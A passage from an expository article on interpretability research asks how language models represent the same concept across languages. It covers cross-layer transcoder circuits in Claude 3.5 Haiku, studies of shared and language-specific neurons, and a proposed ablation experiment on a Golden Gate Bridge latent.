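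They also inspected 50 random neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts. That conflicts with Cammarata's later audit of a different model, in which most neuron poles had one main function. But even if the audit is right, a neuron's main function could be to respond to landmarks in Northern California rather than to one bridge.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

A dictionary for one layer can show that inputs in different languages activate the same latents, but not how earlier layers produce this overlap or how later layers use it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed a concept through all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. This kind of model is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. For each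 prompt, they traced which latents influenced the answer and left out those with little effect.

A language model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the first few layers, some latents detect the language, partly from the opening quotation mark before the answer. Other latents, which respond in many languages, represent the meaning "small" and the request for an opposite. Together these activate latents for "large", which are also shared between languages. Near the end of the network, the model combines "large" with the language to produce the right word, such as "grand" in French.

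The researchers tested this description by replacing one group of latents at a time:

| Latents removed | Latents added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The request for an opposite | A request for a synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| The size of "small" | The heat of "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

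In the first two experiments, the added latents came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese. This is much stronger evidence of a shared representation than finding latents that are active in several languages, because the later layers responded to the English latents as they would to French or Chinese ones. However, the added latents for synonyms needed unnaturally high activations. The researchers used six times the normal level, and the answer switched at about four times in all three languages.

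The languages share these latents only partly. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified circuits. A latent can therefore be active in a language without contributing much to the answer. The latents for "large" also had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, and the non-English words depended more on latents specific to each language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's middle representations are truly multilingual, with English as the default output.

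Their transcoder also does not explain attention, which is an important step here because the request for an opposite seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads draw information from. They found this kind of analysis satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swaps test the circuit more directly, since they change the original model's output.

### Sharing by layer, model size and length of text

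To see how common this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of latents active somewhere in both versions by the number active somewhere in either. For example, if 200 latents were active in English, 200 in French and 100 in both, the overlap would be 100/300, or 33%. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

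The first and last layers were highly specific to each language, while the middle layers shared much more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, where a common alphabet could not help. However, this comparison covers only two models, and each needed its own transcoder, so some of the difference could come from the transcoders.

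In a follow-up in September 2025, researchers at Anthropic noticed that the overlap rose with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, because a longer text gives more latents a chance to fire weakly for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and longer lists of active latents would tend to overlap more. To check, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences, which are about as long as the first on average. The last sentences overlapped more, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first sentences. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, a description of the bridge could match across languages better after several sentences than after the bridge's name alone.

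Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found a similar pattern for grammar. They studied number, gender, tense and other categories in up to 23 languages, using Llama 3 8B, which learned mostly from English, and Aya 23 8B, built for those 23 languages. For each language and category, they trained a probe on the middle layer and listed the 32 latents that most influenced it. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, or about 21 shared latents between two lists. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

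The researchers then ablated every latent that appeared on the lists for at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which is near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%, so this small set accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues also used the shared latents to change the grammar of the model's translations, so the evidence does not rest only on probes, which are not part of the model.

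Later work suggests that languages can appear to share less when researchers describe circuits in more detail. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced matching prompts in several languages through Gemma 2 2B. It described each circuit by the connections between the model's components and the direction along which a signal travels through each connection. The circuits clustered by language, and they differed more between languages with less similar grammar or more distant origins. This suggests that different languages send their own signals through the same components, so two languages can share a component without sharing a representation.

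A shared representation of an entity also doesn't guarantee that a model can use the same facts about it in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, begin from the observation that a model can answer a question that requires several facts in English but fail on the same question in another language. The model might lack a fact in that language, or have it but be unable to retrieve it. In the second case, a bridge latent could fire normally in both languages while the later steps worked only in English.

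### Concept neurons and language neurons

All the shared units in these language models are latents. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on opposites with single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages, which gave 54 prompts. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer, then measured how well that contribution separated the prompts for one word, or in one language, from the rest.

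Tens of neurons strongly distinguished words or attributes such as temperature, and hundreds distinguished languages. In the middle of the network, one neuron contributed more on each of the nine "hot" prompts than on any of the other 45. If the prompts were ranked at random, those nine would come first about once in 5 billion tries, so chance is a very unlikely explanation even with 459,000 neurons. A neuron in an earlier layer distinguished "cold", and its automatically generated description includes both a German word and a Spanish one. Another neuron separated "hot" and "cold" from the words for size and speed.

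These neurons show that a single neuron can track the same meaning across languages. But the test included only six words, so it can't show whether the "hot" neuron also responds to spicy food, deserts or fever. The test also only estimated contributions, and Arora and colleagues didn't report ablating the neuron to see whether the model lost the concept.

No single neuron represented the request for an opposite in every language, whereas one neuron was active on every prompt about state capitals. No single neuron was found to control the output language either. Some of the neurons that identified a language may not represent it, because each language had only six very similar prompts. For example, one of the neurons that best identified English responds to tokens for "Answer", a word that appeared in the prompts.

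The neurons' positions across the layers match those of the transcoder's latents. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, while neurons for attributes were only in the middle layers. Language neurons appeared throughout the network, with a large peak at the end. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found language features in the final layers, and showed that changing these features could suppress one language in a model's output and substitute another.

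Ablations give better evidence of what language neurons do. Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that earlier studies confused the neurons that fire most in a language with those the model needs to process it. They selected neurons by their relevance to a model's performance in English, Chinese or Vietnamese, then switched them off. Performance fell in the chosen language but was largely preserved in the other two. They call the neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive" because the separation is imperfect.

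Such results depend heavily on how researchers measure a neuron's activity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods counted a neuron as active only when its activation was positive, so they ignored negative activations. The newer method compares a neuron's full range of activations between each pair of languages. Switching off the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to performance in the target language as switching off those selected by earlier methods, while preserving performance in other languages.

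*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) examined a model's weights instead of its neurons. It identified a core set important in all three languages studied and a separate set for each language. Zeroing a language's own set caused more selective damage than zeroing the core. This supports a division between shared and language-specific weights, but the core could support grammar or general prediction without representing any particular entity.

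### Four accounts

These findings suggest four answers to what is the same when a model recognises the Golden Gate Bridge in different forms.

| Account | Evidence in its favour | Evidence that is hard for it to explain |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | The "hot" neuron in Llama; the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP | Most latents have no closely matching neuron; CLIP's neurons also respond to related things |
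| Several partly overlapping neurons | Responses to related people and places; several neurons for one word | The best-matching neurons seemed to have little in common with their latents |
| One direction spread over many neurons | The bridge latent; low correlations between latents and neurons | Single neurons that separate a meaning in nine languages |
| Different answers at different layers | Shared latents in the middle and language-specific ones at both ends | Nothing here, but it leaves open which units carry the entity in each layer |

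A dedicated neuron is the least likely of these for a typical entity. The bridge could have one, but a model can recognise far more entities than it has neurons, so most entities could not each have their own. The "John" neuron in Llama shows another difficulty. It promotes the same name for two different people, whereas recognising the bridge requires one unit to respond to many names for the same thing.

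Overlapping neurons would let a model represent many more entities, because it could identify each one by a combination of broad properties such as "in San Francisco". This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. It would also explain why the Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, who shares many properties with Barack Obama.

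The bridge latent fits all three accounts equally well, though it is often taken as evidence for the third. If one neuron were dedicated to the bridge, an autoencoder could learn that neuron's output vector. If several neurons represented different properties of the bridge, their output vectors would add up to a single direction whenever all of them fired. Finding a direction, or steering with it, therefore doesn't show how many neurons produce it.

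The fourth account has the best support because studies of latents and of neurons, in different models, both found language-specific units at the end of the network and shared units in the middle. This account is compatible with any of the other three. A model might use separate neurons for "Golden Gate" and 金門大橋 near the input, a few overlapping neurons in the middle, and separate neurons again for the words of the answer.

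### An ablation to separate them

Researchers could begin by measuring how much each neuron contributes to the bridge latent. If d is the direction along which the latent reads the stream, and normalisation is left aside, a neuron with activation a and output vector w contributes

c = a(w·d)

to the reading. The effective number of neurons is then

N = (sum of c)² / (sum of c²)

where both sums cover only the positive contributions. If one neuron supplies everything, N is 1, and if ten contribute equally, it is 10. If three neurons supply 50%, 30% and 20%, it is about 2.6. Some of the reading arrives through attention, so researchers would also have to trace it back to neurons at earlier tokens.

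A small N would count against the third account. It would not show that the model relies on those neurons, which requires switching them off. The researchers should choose the neurons from English descriptions of the bridge alone, and then test the model on new English descriptions, Chinese ones and photographs. The accounts predict different amounts of damage in a middle layer:

| What researchers remove | One dedicated neuron | Several overlapping neurons | A direction spread over many |
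|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron with the largest contribution | The model no longer recognises the bridge in any form | Recognition gets somewhat worse, as it does for related places | Almost no change |
| The 20 neurons with the largest contributions | As above, with some unrelated damage | The model no longer recognises the bridge, and related places suffer too | A small loss |
| The direction d itself | The model no longer recognises the bridge | The same | The same |

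The last row is the same for all three accounts, so removing only the direction can't distinguish between them. Repeating the first two tests layer by layer would test the fourth account. Ablating early neurons chosen from English text should mainly affect English descriptions. In the middle layers, the effect should extend to Chinese descriptions and photographs. Near the end, the effect should depend on the language of the answer, even if the question contains only a picture.

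The questions would need care, since a model could answer that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco just because the two names often appear together. Lindsey and colleagues found that even when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Describing the bridge without naming it, and asking about its colour or length, would make such shortcuts less useful.

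The researchers would also need to compare the results with those for equally active neurons chosen at random, and for questions about Alcatraz, other suspension bridges and unrelated Chinese topics. If the model failed on everything about San Francisco, the neurons would represent something broader than the bridge. If it failed only in Chinese, they would more likely be involved in processing that language. The researchers could also replace the neurons' activations with those for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. If the neurons represent the bridge, the model should then give the right answers for Sydney, not just make more mistakes.
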